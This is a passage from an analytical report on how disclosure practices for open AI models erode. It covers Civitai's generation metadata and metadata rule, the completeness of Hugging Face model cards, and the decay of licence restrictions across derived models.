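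That figure looks too good. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues note that some prompts are unknown, because members can upload pictures made on their own machines. Yet they count 1,214,284 prompts for November and December 2023, only 235 fewer than the 1,214,519 pictures in their monthly table for the same period, so they may have counted blank entries as prompts. The number of unique prompts is also surprisingly high, since people tend to make several pictures from one prompt. DiffusionDB, an older collection that they cite, has 14 million images but only 1.8 million unique prompts.

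The true share with a prompt could therefore be well below 93%, and the share with everything needed to reproduce the picture can only be lower. Wagner and Cetinic don't report a share for their much larger collection of 40.6 million pictures either. Researchers can request both datasets and could count the filled fields directly.

Any such count would probably overstate how common the practice is. It would cover only pictures that people chose to post on a site built around sharing models, and some of these come from Civitai's own generator, which already has the settings. But both collections end before 2025, when Civitai seems to have begun requiring settings on some pictures, so they show what people and their software did without that requirement.

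### Training records in adapter files

Adapter files can hold a similar record of how they were trained. Wagner and Cetinic reproduce parts of two such records. One includes the number of training steps, 3,940, and full-sentence captions. The other includes the number of training images, 108, and counts of the tags that described them, such as 84 for "bare shoulders" and 51 for "sword". The maker can consult this record before training an improved version, and other people can reuse the settings.

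These records are less common than one might expect from the picture datasets. In July 2026 Africa and colleagues found rich training metadata in fewer than a quarter of 63,288 image adapters. Wagner and Cetinic had earlier found a similar share on Civitai, using a narrower measure. They could identify the kind of captioning software the maker had used for about 11,000 of the site's 40,000 most downloaded models, or 28%. They needed readable captions with at least five recognizable terms, so some of the remaining files may have contained other training details.

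This low coverage shows that the private benefit of having a record does little to get one made unless the training program writes it automatically. Someone who trains an adapter once and is happy with it has no pressing reason to add the missing record by hand. The coverage doesn't show that makers are secretive, since the amount of detail depends largely on the training program.

When these records exist, they can reveal things an uploader would probably leave out of a voluntary description. About half of the models with readable captions had at least one tag from the sexual category of Danbooru, an anime image board whose vocabulary many captioning programs use. Roughly 5.6% had tags that usually refer to sexualized depictions of minors. The tags came from software and may describe some training images wrongly, but they still give outsiders a lead to investigate. They also give the uploader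 a strong reason to delete the record.

The training images themselves are mostly undisclosed, according to Wagner and Cetinic, though Civitai lets members share them. Its older training tool asked members whether to publish the dataset with the model, and the site added the same questions to the replacement tool in November 2026.

### What wears the practice away

Much of the loss is accidental, and the person posting may not have known that the picture contained metadata. Many social networks compress pictures on upload and discard the embedded text. ComingSoonWP, a how-to site, attributes Civitai's error message about missing metadata to ordinary steps such as editing a picture or exporting it as a JPEG.

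Pictures made in several steps are a deeper problem. In *(Suggesion) Saving images with the generation metadata*, a user asks the developer of an open image tool to save settings with its pictures. The developer answers that the tool's image-writing library doesn't support the kind of tags ComfyUI uses, and that an exported picture usually combines many generations, so it is unclear what the record should contain. One prompt and one seed fully describe a picture made in a single run, but no short block of text will reproduce a picture after the user has regenerated the hands four times and pasted in a different sky.

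Some makers want to keep their prompts secret, especially if they sell them. Publishing a prompt may also bring less attention than it used to. In November 2026 Civitai changed its image search to match what a picture shows instead of its prompt text, so withholding the prompt no longer makes a maker's images harder to find through that search.

Others withhold their settings for privacy. A prompt for a sexual picture can be embarrassing, and ComfyUI's saved workflow can include the names of files the user loaded, such as a photograph labelled with a client's surname. People who discover this after posting may stop saving settings altogether, including the harmless ones.

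Civitai now has paid models and versions that only buyers can use, and since November 2026 members can commission an adapter from another member. Sellers benefit when a picture's settings name the paid model, because viewers who like the picture learn what to buy. But the training record inside the model's file could help a competitor make a substitute, so sellers have a reason to remove it. It is unclear whether sellers keep the settings and remove the record, but if they do, a growing market could make picture settings more common while adapter records disappear.

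### Civitai's rule for explicit images

By September 2025 Civitai had made metadata mandatory for sexual images. *How to guarantee metadata in your hideously complicated ComfyUI workflow* (2025), a member's guide on the site, reports that the rule covers "everything remotely spicy" and that the metadata must be in a specific format. The rule appears to date from April 2025, when the site tightened its moderation and began hiding content that lacked sufficient metadata.

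Civitai's reasons for the metadata rule are less clear than its reasons for the changes as a whole. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported that the site had banned several kinds of content under pressure from payment processors. *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025), Civitai's review of its moderation that year, confirms that it added content categories in April to meet payment processors' needs. The review doesn't mention the metadata rule, but it lists prompts among the texts that Civitai scans. This suggests a purpose for the rule, since a prompt can reveal what the maker asked for when the picture alone leaves doubt, for instance about a character's age.

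Civitai lost its payment processor despite the changes. On 22 May 2025, it announced in *Policy Update* that it would remove all depictions of real people, including deepfake adapters, because the payment companies it was talking to required this. Card payments were due to stop the next day, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. The site resumed card payments that October through Stripe, on a version called Civitai Green. Civitai credits its moderation system as a whole, so it is impossible to tell whether the metadata rule helped.

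One case shows the rule's effect on the settings more clearly. The September guide uses an add-on that traces a ComfyUI diagram backwards until it finds steps it recognizes. The add-on fails on unusual diagrams, so the guide adds placeholder settings for it to find. The site accepts the result even though these settings may not describe how the image was made. The guide's author is open about this, arguing that the usual settings mean little for such a complicated diagram and that anyone who wants full accuracy can leave the entire workflow in the file.

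This example shows how coverage can rise while accuracy falls. Before the rule, a maker with an unusual workflow could upload an image without readable settings, and visitors would know they were missing. Now that maker has a reason to supply something, and visitors can't easily tell a true record from filler. One guide doesn't establish how often this happens, but it is aimed at people with the same problem.

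The rule also makes later counts harder to interpret. Wagner and Cetinic found that the share of Civitai's pictures rated above the mildest level rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. If the rule applies to everything above that level, it would have covered four out of five pictures posted in that month, and researchers could measure voluntary sharing of settings only in the remaining fifth.

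### Whether the settings inform the public

A settings block that is still in the file can show the public that a picture is AI-made, although it wasn't designed for that purpose. Few people would add a seed and a sampler to an ordinary photograph, so a program that finds them can reasonably flag the picture as suspected AI output.

Missing generation settings are much weaker evidence about whether a picture is AI-made than settings that are present. Suppose a social network hosts 1,000 pictures, of which 500 are AI-made, and 150 of those still have their settings. If no photograph has any, every picture with settings is AI-made, but so are 350 of the 850 pictures without them, or 41%. Finding no settings therefore lowers the chance that a picture is AI-made only from 50% to 41%.

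The text is also easy to forge, because nothing in it proves who wrote it. Someone could delete it from a fake photograph, or add it to a real one to make an embarrassing scene look invented. In *Do you use image metadata to moderate images?*, the moderation company Sightengine says it ignores metadata for this reason and examines only the pixels. The weakness is real, though Sightengine has an interest in pointing it out because it sells pixel analysis. Signed provenance standards try to address this weakness by making changes to the record detectable.

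Most viewers will never open a file to look for the settings saved in it. The settings are easiest to read on Civitai, where visitors already expect pictures to be AI-made, and they tend to be lost when someone reposts a picture where viewers don't expect that. A social network could read the settings at upload, before compressing the picture, and add a visible label. This would help with people who post AI pictures without thinking to mention it, but anyone who meant to deceive could avoid the label by uploading a screenshot of the picture instead.

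## How many models have cards and what the cards leave out

Image tools save generation settings automatically, but a person has to write most of a model card, often including information that no program recorded. Cards are therefore better evidence of how much people disclose when disclosure takes work.

### How the model card became the front page

Margaret Mitchell and eight colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), while at Google. Their template has nine sections, including intended uses, training data and ethical considerations. Developers are also expected to break down test results by group and by combinations of groups, so the maker of a face classifier would have to show whether it failed more often on, say, older women.

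*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how the people who proposed model cards then brought the idea to Hugging Face. A card there is a text file called README.md in the model's folder. The file starts with metadata fields, and the rest is free text that Hugging Face displays as the model's page. If the file is missing, visitors see a blank page, which gives developers a mild but constant reminder to write a card.

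Hugging Face also supplies a template with a heading for each topic, but the sections on bias, risks and limitations are optional. Its guidance divides the work among developers, specialists in social impact and managers. Few uploaders have such a team. *Responsible AI in the OSS*, by Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, counted 456,545 ready-to-use models on the site in June 2024, 88% of them published by individuals.

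### Coverage and completeness

Almost every popular model has a card. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on 11 January 2026 and found cards for 498 (99.6%). They found an explicit licence for 85.0%, some safety-specific content for 75.2%, and a reference to a use policy for only 21.2%. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, similarly found cards for 993 of 1,000 top models. But when they looked for detailed cards, only 231 of the 926 in English had at least 1,000 words of description, excluding code.

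Documentation is much worse across the whole site. Of the 456,545 models in the June 2024 count, 15.9% had any documentation of performance, 2.2% had documentation of risks or limitations, and 0.7% had documentation of carbon emissions from training. About one in a thousand had all three.

The gap between 75.2% and 2.2% partly reflects the difference between famous and obscure models, but the researchers also measured different things. Chae and colleagues searched the cards for safety-related words. More than half of the 500 models matched the category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, which seems too high for every match to be a real discussion of weapons. Some may be passing mentions, such as the name of a chemistry test. Chakraborti and colleagues instead checked whether someone had filled in the relevant section, and did not count placeholders such as "More information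 needed", which some training programs insert automatically.

Those placeholders had probably inflated older counts. *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), the standard reference, found that developers filled in the training section most consistently and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least. In their later count, Chakraborti and colleagues also found that those three sections were rare, but after removing the placeholders they found far less risk documentation than the earlier study had reported.

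### What even good cards omit

Toma and colleagues narrowed their top 1,000 down to 48 long, English-language cards for base models, with no more than one from any organization. They then sorted the text of each card under the headings of the 2019 template, with two practical headings added. These cards are about as good as cards get, and they still have large gaps:

| Item | Cards without it, out of 48 |
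|---|---|
| Training datasets | 3 |
| Evaluation datasets | 11 |
| Ethical considerations | 13 |
| Licence | 14 |
| Uses the model is unsuitable for | 19 |
| A contact for questions | 27 |
| Results for combinations of groups | 44 |

Some gaps are harmless because the item doesn't apply to every model. For example, 45 cards omitted another template item, the score at which a classifier returns a positive result, but a program that writes stories has no such score. The omission in the last row is harder to excuse, because comparing results across groups was one of the main purposes of the original proposal.

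A filled-in section may also contain very little. Chae and colleagues complain that many safety sections warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing what anyone tested or under what conditions the model failed. A card from a developer with more support, reproduced in *Navigating Uncertainties* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), is more specific. The team gave its model photographs of people, asked it to write a résumé, a dating profile and an account of a recent arrest for each person, and compared the answers by gender and race. The card also warns that the model will offer a medical diagnosis if asked. Counting filled sections would not distinguish this card from one with only the generic warning.

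Developers also rarely disclose whether a model was distilled from another model or trained on another model's judgements of which answers were better. Chae and colleagues found no standard way of reporting these influences, so users can't tell where a model's tendency to refuse or moralize came from.

### Differences between companies

How much safety vocabulary a card contained depended more on the model's developer than on its popularity. Cards from Meta and Google used many of the terms Chae and colleagues searched for, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models used few. Cards from the same company also had similar wording.

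One company's choice can have a large effect on these figures. Alibaba's Qwen models made up 19.2% of the 500 popular models. Alibaba has a usage policy for them on its website, but the researchers did not count it because neither the cards nor the licences mention it. If Alibaba added a link to each card, the share of popular models with a use policy would rise from 21.2% to 40.4% without any change to the policy itself.

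This pattern suggests that uploaders share a norm of having a card but no norm about its contents. Large companies seem to follow their own house styles instead. A few documentation teams write many of the cards that people read, so the completeness of popular models' cards is easier to change than the number of uploaders suggests. One company could also reverse an improvement just as quickly.

### Disclosure of training data over time

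Showing whether disclosure is declining requires counts over time. Longpre and colleagues provide the best long series, which they weighted by downloads. They took the 200 most-downloaded models in each of 265 weeks between June 2020 and August 2025, for a total of 2,875 models that accounted for about half of all downloads. Paid annotators with computing backgrounds read each model's card, and its paper or code page where necessary, to identify the datasets the developer had used. A model counted as having available data only if its developer had named the main datasets and all of them were public.

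| Share of downloads | To 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data named and public | 79.3% | 58.5% | 53.5% | 39.8% |
| Training data not disclosed | 9.8% | 23.4% | 31.6% | 43.1% |
| Licence undocumented | 17.3% | 29.5% | 27.7% | 31.2% |
| Quantized models | 0.0% | 1.1% | 3.8% | 12.2% |

In their discussion, Longpre and colleagues wrongly describe the fall from 79% to 39% as a fall in models that disclose *any* information about training data. Their own table shows that 43.1% of downloads in 2025 went to models with no disclosure, so 56.9% went to models with at least some, such as a statement that the developer had used text from the web. The comparable figure for the years up to 2022 is 90.2%, so the decline is still large.

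Part of the decline may come from the annotation rules. For a derivative model, annotators considered only the data used in that derivation step, and marked the data as undisclosed if the documentation mentioned none. Making a plain quantized copy may involve no training data, so a maker with nothing to disclose could still be counted as not disclosing. If the annotators marked every quantized model as undisclosed, these models would explain about 12 of the 33 percentage points by which non-disclosure rose, and most of the rise between 2024 and 2025. But excluding all quantized models would raise the 2025 share of models with public data to only about 45%, so the rule can't explain most of the long-term decline.

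The mix of downloaded models also changed. Before late 2022, most downloads were of small text-analysis models such as Google's BERT, which learned from public text. The most downloaded models later included large text and image generators, whose developers can have commercial or legal reasons not to name their training data. The average could therefore have fallen without any developer becoming more secretive. That would still be a bad sign for the norm, because the developers of newer models evidently followed it less often.

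### Tests of how models behave after tampering

Safety tests of an open-weight model's original version cover only part of its risk, because users can change the model afterwards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) argues that developers should also test how a model behaves after tampering, such as fine-tuning on unsafe data or deleting some of its components. Most technical reports for the leading open-weight models don't include such tests. The paper identifies only one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported deliberately harmful fine-tuning before release.

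RAND, a nonprofit research institute, published a broader review in May 2026. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that developers still rely on evaluation practices designed mostly for closed models, which don't account for the distinct risks of open weights. They propose four criteria (PE1 to PE4) for "proportional evaluation", meaning evaluation suited to those risks. They reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, and found that one family met all four criteria and most met none. That family may not be gpt-oss, because the criteria may differ from the tampering test that gpt-oss underwent.

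These results are more worrying than an empty card on a hobbyist's page, because some of the model families come from well-funded laboratories. But even these laboratories may not have a tampering test ready to run, since there are few standard tools for it.

### Why developers leave sections empty

Tang and colleagues interviewed 17 developers who had published generative models on Hugging Face or GitHub. Many were unsure what belonged in a card, how to measure it, or whose job it was to report it. As a result, the same blank section may mean that the developer couldn't fill it in, saw no point in doing so, or didn't want people to know the answer.

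Developers of generative models were often unable to provide the information a card calls for because the models have so many possible uses. A developer of story-writing models found no good test of storytelling and saw no reason to report mathematics scores instead. An academic team knew that its model made things up but not how often, so its card could give only a general warning. Another team's card had a proper section on bias because the organization's ethics staff had offered to help write it. Developers may exaggerate this difficulty, though. One thought toxicity depended too much on culture to document, but Tang and colleagues point to research that measures it across cultures.

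Indifference to documentation often began with readers. Two developers had put real effort into sections on ethics and bias but received no useful response. One thought people approved of such sections but didn't find them necessary. Users of the story-writing models skipped the documentation and asked questions on Discord, a chat service. In the inequality for an uploader's choice, the chance that anyone notices a disclosure and the credit for making it are both tiny.

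Developers may also care less about a task that seems to be someone else's. One developer saw no need to report gender bias because the dataset was public and other people might be checking it. Another used its card to tell users to test the model's quality in their own application. This can be sensible, since users know their application better, but the testing may not get done if they assume the developer has already done it. One team filled the space by pasting the same liability disclaimer into every card, without addressing the question.

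Several participants admitted leaving information out on purpose. Some had trained on copyrighted material and published the size of the dataset but not details that could expose them to a lawsuit. A developer at a company feared that releasing a dataset would help competitors. Another, when Tang and colleagues asked about missing limitations, replied, "why would anyone want to share their weaknesses". The interviews can't show how common each motive is. People who volunteer for a study of documentation probably care about it more than most uploaders do, so the sample may understate indifference.

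Chakraborti and colleagues found that, among 7,092 models with known sizes and public training data, the odds of a card having a risk section were about 2.5 times as high if the developer had also reported an evaluation. This fits the idea that developers who test their models have more to report, though conscientious developers may simply both test their models and write about risks.

Competitive models show the opposite pattern. Hugging Face ran a public ranking of language models from May 2023 to June 2024, and 789 of the 7,092 models took part. A one-standard-deviation increase in a model's score was associated with 53% lower odds of having a risk section. For a model with the group's average probability of having one, that would mean a drop from 8.7% to about 4%. The developers of the best-scoring models were presumably not the least able to test them, so inability seems an unlikely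 explanation. They may have cared only about the ranking or preferred not to put weaknesses next to a good score, but the data can't distinguish between these motives.

Each reason for leaving something out needs a different response. Better tests would help developers who are unable to report something, and comments from readers might help those who think nobody cares. Neither would do much to get a developer to disclose copyrighted data they are hiding. That may take a rule or a legal safe harbour.

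### Whether readers penalize silence

If unravelling worked for model cards, users would suspect the worst of a blank section and choose another model, so popular models should have the fullest cards. Popular models do have fuller cards to some extent, at least for ordinary documentation. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the most-downloaded tenth of 66,909 models with the bottom 80%. The median card had 451 words in the popular group and 234 in the other. A random model from the popular group would have a longer card than a random model from the other group about 65% of the time. Card length was also the most useful of the 26 features in the paper's best program for predicting popularity.

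The relationship with downloads seems to disappear for safety content. Among the top 500 models, Chae and colleagues found that downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance-related terms a card contained. The 124 models with no safety-specific content were still among the most popular on the site.

These findings are compatible. The popular cards in the larger study were longer, and they had more code examples and more links to papers and source code, which help someone get a model running. Wu and colleagues checked for discussion of risks only in a reading of 18 popular cards, 12 of which had something on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. The two samples also differ. A comparison within the top 500 can't show how those models differ from the hundreds of thousands below them, and any relationship is harder to detect among models that are all popular.

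Even the link between card length and downloads doesn't show that readers reward disclosure. A developer may improve a card after a model becomes popular and users keep asking the same questions. A famous company attracts downloads through its name and also employs people to write documentation. Wu and colleagues point out that they didn't fully control for reputation, and they don't claim that longer cards cause popularity. Downloads are also an imperfect measure of what people think of a model, because some come from scripts that fetch it automatically without anyone reading its card.

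*What's documented in AI?* (2024), the preprint of the 32,111-card study, provides more informative evidence from an intervention in which researchers wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none. The addition was "moderately correlated" with an increase in weekly downloads. This is some evidence that documentation attracts users, but it doesn't show which part of the card did so. Visitors may have valued the instructions and ignored the limitations. The models had also already become popular without good cards.

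A better experiment would show comparable visitors the same model page with and without a limitations section, and record how many downloaded the model. It could also compare a blank section with an explicit statement that the developer had not tested for bias. Until someone runs such a test, the evidence fits the narrower expectation that users reward facts they need themselves and mostly overlook missing information about harm to others. Some developers also told Tang and colleagues that nobody responded to their ethics sections, which is consistent with this expectation.

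### Machine-written cards

If the main obstacle to writing cards is time, a language model could remove it. Toma and colleagues built a tool that writes a card from a model's files and any associated paper, and tried it on the same 48 well-documented models. Other language models then checked each section against the files. They found no errors in 26 of the cards, and one to three incorrect sections out of about 34 in each of the other 22.

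About 60% of the errors were mismatches with a source, such as a wrong dataset size. A stronger language model would probably make fewer of these. Roughly 23% were claims that the sources didn't support. In one case the tool inferred a model's language specialty from its name, and in others it guessed which data the developers had used. These guesses are more damaging than a blank because a reader has no reason to doubt them.

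The tool did best on technical details. It left the description of training data preparation empty in 7 cards, compared with 20 for the human authors. But it couldn't name the training datasets for 17 models and found no caveats for 12, compared with 3 in each case for the human authors. Its results depended heavily on whether the model had a paper. When the researchers took the papers away from the 26 models that had them, the tool could no longer explain why the developers of any of those models had chosen their training data.

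Most uploads have no paper, and for a merge of two image models, a tool that generates cards might have only a weights file and perhaps a configuration file to work from. Automatic cards would therefore help most with models that are already well documented. For the rest, they could raise coverage and the number of filled sections while adding little information, much as the old placeholders did. They might also be harder to detect than placeholders, which researchers could find by searching for their wording.

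A tool could help more by filling in what it can verify and asking the uploader about the rest. For training data, it might offer three answers besides a list of datasets: "I don't know", "I didn't check" and "I'd rather not say". Answering would take a few seconds, and readers could tell uploaders who don't know from those who don't want to say. An uploader with something to hide could still choose "I don't know", but would have to lie to do so, whereas now they can just leave the section blank.

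## How disclosures are lost when models are modified and re-released

When someone fine-tunes, merges or quantizes a model, most of its abilities carry over automatically with the weights, but the uploader has to copy or link the original model's card and licence. The new model works equally well without them, so no error prompts anyone to add them if they're missing.

Some licences require uploaders to pass their terms on. Google's Gemma licence, an example given by Laufer and colleagues, requires anyone who shares a derivative model to give recipients a copy of the agreement, including its list of forbidden uses. But the uploader still has to attach the copy. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a mismatch, because people expect restrictions to pass down a lineage, but in practice each uploader decides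 whether to restate them. The study is the most direct measurement of how quickly a disclosure disappears along a lineage.

### Tracing restrictions through a million links

Xu and colleagues listed all 2,142,823 public model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025 and looked for the models each was derived from. They relied first on metadata fields, then on model card text and naming conventions, such as the suffix "GGUF" for a common type of quantized copy. This produced 1,033,781 links between models.

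They then used a program to score each model's licence for ethical-use restrictions. It looked for prohibitions like "must not" near words for harmful uses, such as weapons or surveillance, and for references to an acceptable-use policy. If a repository had no licence file but named a known licence in its metadata, the program scored that licence's standard text, so one correct tag was enough for a model to count as carrying the restriction. In a test on 200 licence texts, 96% of the texts the program flagged did restrict harmful uses, and it flagged 91% of the texts that had such restrictions.

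The lineages start from 1,916 source models, each with a restriction and no recorded parent. The researchers found 133,812 descendants within ten derivation steps of these models.

### A half-life of 1.31 steps

The share of descendants that still showed a restriction fell by half every 1.31 derivation steps. This figure comes from an exponential curve, which fitted the overall decline closely (R² = 0.98). On that curve, the share left after *n* steps is 0.5 raised to the power *n*/1.31:

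- after one step, 0.5^(1/1.31) ≈ 0.59, or 59%
- after three steps, 0.59³ ≈ 0.20, or 20%
- after seven steps, 0.59⁷ ≈ 0.025, or 2.5%

The 59% at each step corresponds to *r*, the chance that a maker passes on the parent's disclosure, in the argument for decay. At that rate, about 7% of restrictions are still visible after five steps, compared with 33% and 77% for the values of 0.8 and 0.95 used in the examples there.

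The curve also suggests that uploaders rarely restore a lost restriction. The share approaches zero in deep lineages, whereas it would level off at about 20% if one in ten uploaders restored the restriction whenever the parent's page lacked it. This makes sense, because an uploader who finds no licence on the parent's page may not know there was ever a restriction.

Errors in the links can make the loss look larger or smaller than it is. When the researchers checked 417 repositories against judgements by the language model GPT-5, their method identified parents with about 94% accuracy overall, but it wrongly assigned a parent to about three in ten of the models that had none. A model falsely linked to a restricted parent looks as if its maker dropped the restriction, which exaggerates the loss. A model whose maker concealed its parent may not appear in any lineage, and such makers probably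 pass on fewer terms than most, so omitting their models would understate the loss. The half-life is therefore less certain than its two decimal places suggest.

### Whether an outsider can tell which terms apply

Xu and colleagues also asked whether the public record is good enough to determine a model's restrictions. They put each descendant into one of four audit states:

- **Decidable:** the model's licence and those of its ancestors give enough evidence to settle which restrictions apply.
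- **Inconsistent:** the model has a permissive licence, which allows almost any use, but an ancestor has an OpenRAIL licence, a type whose restrictions are meant to pass to derivatives.
- **Undecidable because evidence is missing:** the model itself has no licence that the researchers could classify.
- **Undecidable because evidence is ambiguous:** the model has a licence, but an ancestor lacks one, or the model merges restrictive and permissive parents without enough evidence to reconcile them.

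The auditable share is the proportion of models that are decidable or inconsistent. It is easy to confuse with retention, but a model can count towards one and not the other. If someone fine-tunes a Llama model and releases it under the permissive Apache licence, the new licence drops Llama's restrictions, but the model can still count as decidable. A model whose uploader restates every restriction can count as ambiguous because its grandparent has no licence.

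| Derivation steps from the source | Restrictions retained, on the fitted curve | Auditable share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 38% |
| 2 to 4 | 35% falling to 12% | above 50% at some steps |
| 6 | 4% | 26% |
| 7 | 2.5% | 9% |

The auditable share drops sharply at the first step, partly recovers and then drops again. A model with an unlicensed ancestor can't be auditable, so the share most likely recovers because models with clear licences have more descendants than those without. Many first-generation models are probably personal experiments that nobody builds on, which lower the share at the first step but don't affect later ones.

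Xu and colleagues define the "governance horizon" as the first step at which the auditable share is 20% or less, and they find that this is step seven. They describe the result as insensitive to the threshold, and the horizon stays at seven steps for a threshold of 10% and falls only to six for 30%. At 40%, however, the horizon is a single step, so fewer than half of the source models' direct children can be audited. Auditing has almost completely failed by step seven, and it would be a mistake to treat shorter lineages as safe.

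However, visitors can sometimes infer an undecidable model's licence. If a quantized copy has no licence but links to a parent with one, they can reasonably assume that the parent's terms still apply. Xu and colleagues count the copy as undecidable because its own evidence is missing, even though they found the parent. Visitors can therefore recover part of the 62% loss at the first step by following links. This becomes harder with depth, since a single missing link can cut a model off from all the pages above it.

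Merging models looks like a minor cause of disclosure loss compared with the many uploaders who state no licence. It could still contribute, because a person who combines models with conflicting licences has to choose between them. Among 3,304 merges with at least one restricted parent, 6.6% of those with mixed parents ended up under a permissive licence, compared with 4.5% of those whose parents were all restricted. This small difference persisted after several statistical adjustments, although the groups still differed in the age of the models.

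### Three policies a platform could adopt

Xu and colleagues simulated what would happen if Hugging Face tried to fix missing licences. They compared three policies:

- **Inherit the strictest terms:** a model without a licence gets the strictest terms found among its ancestors.
- **Inherit only when ancestors agree:** a model gets its ancestors' terms if they all have the same type, and otherwise stays ambiguous.
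- **Require a declaration:** every model must end up with definite terms. It inherits them where possible, and gets a restrictive licence by default if there is nothing to inherit.

The simulations varied the share of unlicensed models that the platform reached, and each ran 500 times with a different random selection. The table shows the average governance horizon in derivation steps, which is 7 without any policy.

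| Unlicensed models reached | Inherit the strictest terms | Inherit only when ancestors agree | Require a declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| 75% | 8.5 | 8.4 | 19.8 |
| 100% | over 30 | over 30 | over 30 |

When enforcement is partial, requiring a declaration works better than an inheritance rule because of orphan lineages, in which no ancestor has a licence to inherit. Suppose a student trains an image model from scratch and uploads it without a licence, and someone later merges it with Inkwell, the merged model from the greeting-card example. An inheritance rule can't give the student's model a licence because the model has no ancestors, so the new merge's terms stay ambiguous however carefully its maker fills in the licence field. If the platform had required a declaration, the student would have had to choose terms before anyone else used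 the model.

Xu and colleagues call orphan lineages the structural bottleneck, but their results suggest that orphans are only part of the problem. Both inheritance policies also push the horizon beyond 30 steps when applied to every unlicensed model, even though they leave the orphans unresolved. This is partly because the analysis includes only descendants of restricted sources. Each descendant therefore has at least one ancestor with usable terms, and an orphan can affect it only through another parent. Orphans are a more serious obstacle for models outside this group, which the horizon doesn't measure.

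The averages at 75% enforcement can also mislead. For the declaration policy, horizons ranged from 8 steps to over 30, so the average of 19.8 probably combines runs in which little changed with runs in which the horizon disappeared. A platform that reached three-quarters of its unlicensed models couldn't count on a horizon of 20 steps. Its success would depend on whether it happened to reach the models that many others descend from. This suggests starting with those models instead of choosing at random, though the simulation did not test that approach.

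The simulation also assumes any definite answer is a good one. If the student wanted everyone to use the model freely, the restrictive default would be wrong, but the simulation would still count the model as resolved. Real uploaders might also pick the first licence in the menu, as some Civitai members supply placeholder settings to satisfy its metadata rule. The policy would certainly improve coverage, but its effect on accuracy is unknown.

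### The comparison with Python packages

Xu and colleagues argue that the collapse comes from how people reuse open-weight models, not from open sharing in general. Their evidence is a comparison with PyPI, the main public index of Python software packages. A package lists the other packages it needs in a machine-readable file and usually won't work without them, so its maker has a strong reason to keep the list correct.

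The researchers started from packages under strict copyleft licences such as the GPL, which require modified versions to keep the same terms. They rated the licence of each dependent package from 0 for permissive to 1 for strict. The average rating fell to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 through step five. The retention of model restrictions, by contrast, fell towards zero.

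The two measurements differ in ways that favour PyPI, so the contrast is only suggestive. PyPI's average excludes packages without a usable licence, whereas the model curve counts models without one as having lost their restrictions. If missing licences cause most of the loss among models, excluding those models would make the curve fall much less. A package that depends on another is also not a modified copy of it. At the first step, which has the most data, PyPI's average falls by 47%, about as much as the fitted curve for models. Software licences seem to persist better over several steps, but this comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from machine-readable lists.

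### How much deep loss matters

The half-life applies to ethical-use restrictions in licences, which some uploaders may be glad to lose. Other disclosures probably don't all disappear at that rate. Memory requirements probably last longer than licence restrictions because users ask about them, but descriptions of the original training data probably don't. Nobody has measured the decay of these other disclosures in the same way.

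The study also covers only one point in time on a fast-growing site. When Wu and colleagues crawled Hugging Face on 28 February 2026, they found 2,669,509 public model repositories, about a quarter more than Xu and colleagues had found in October. Repeating the study could show whether newer uploaders pass on terms more or less often, and whether makers go back to add missing licences.

More importantly, the half-life gives a model that nobody downloads the same weight as one with a million users. Longpre and colleagues report that 7% of downloads in their sample of popular models went to models with two or more rounds of derivation. The breakdown of second-round methods in the same chart adds up to at least 16%, so the real figure may be higher. Long lineages may also be more common among less popular models, which the sample leaves out. Even so, most people who download from Hugging Face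 seem to get an original model or one close to it.

Losing disclosures at the first step therefore matters more than the governance horizon might suggest, and losing them many steps later matters less. Models made by fine-tuning, further pretraining or quantizing an original model account for about 41% of downloads in the same chart. A platform would help far more users by persuading uploaders to restate the terms at that first step than by fixing losses at the seventh.

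Download counts don't entirely settle the question, because a company might download a fourth-generation merge once and put it in an app with a million customers. Rarely downloaded models can also do serious harm, particularly if someone made them to do what the original licence forbids.

### Shorter cards and looser licences

Model cards, like licence restrictions, tend to shrink when models are modified. In a study of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative model's card is on average about 5,000 characters shorter than its parent's, or roughly half as long. About 30% of derivative models have cards containing the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". This wording appears in cards for fine-tunes and adapters but not for merges or quantized copies, so it probably comes from particular training programs.

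A shorter model card doesn't necessarily mean that disclosures were lost, since an adapter's maker can link to ten pages of test results instead of repeating them. The drop in length also doesn't show which parts disappeared. A better measure would record whether each derived model's card contains or links to specific facts from the parent's card, such as the parent model's known faults.

Almost all models that belong to a family have a model card, though some cards are only a few characters long. Across the whole site, 67% of models have one. Modified models therefore tend to have less detailed cards rather than no card, and counting cards would miss most of the change.

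Licences also change in a consistent direction. Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of parent and child models across 320,065 derivation links and found that 14.98% differed. They then put the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted these changes, and 84% of the changes went from an earlier licence to a later one. Commercial and restrictive licences, such as those for Gemma and Llama, were mostly near the start of the order, with permissive and copyleft licences mostly near the end. Gemma's licence most often changed to the permissive Apache or MIT licences, neither of which includes Gemma's list of forbidden uses.

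The two studies count different things, which may explain why one finds a licence change in 15% of links while the other finds that 41% of restrictions are lost at each step. The 15% appears to cover only pairs in which both models state a licence, including many parent models with permissive licences whose terms are easy to keep. Xu and colleagues start from restricted models and count a blank licence field as a loss. If both figures are roughly right, a large part of the loss comes from uploaders who leave the field empty instead of choosing a looser licence. That would be encouraging for platforms, since an empty field is easier to detect than an incorrect one.

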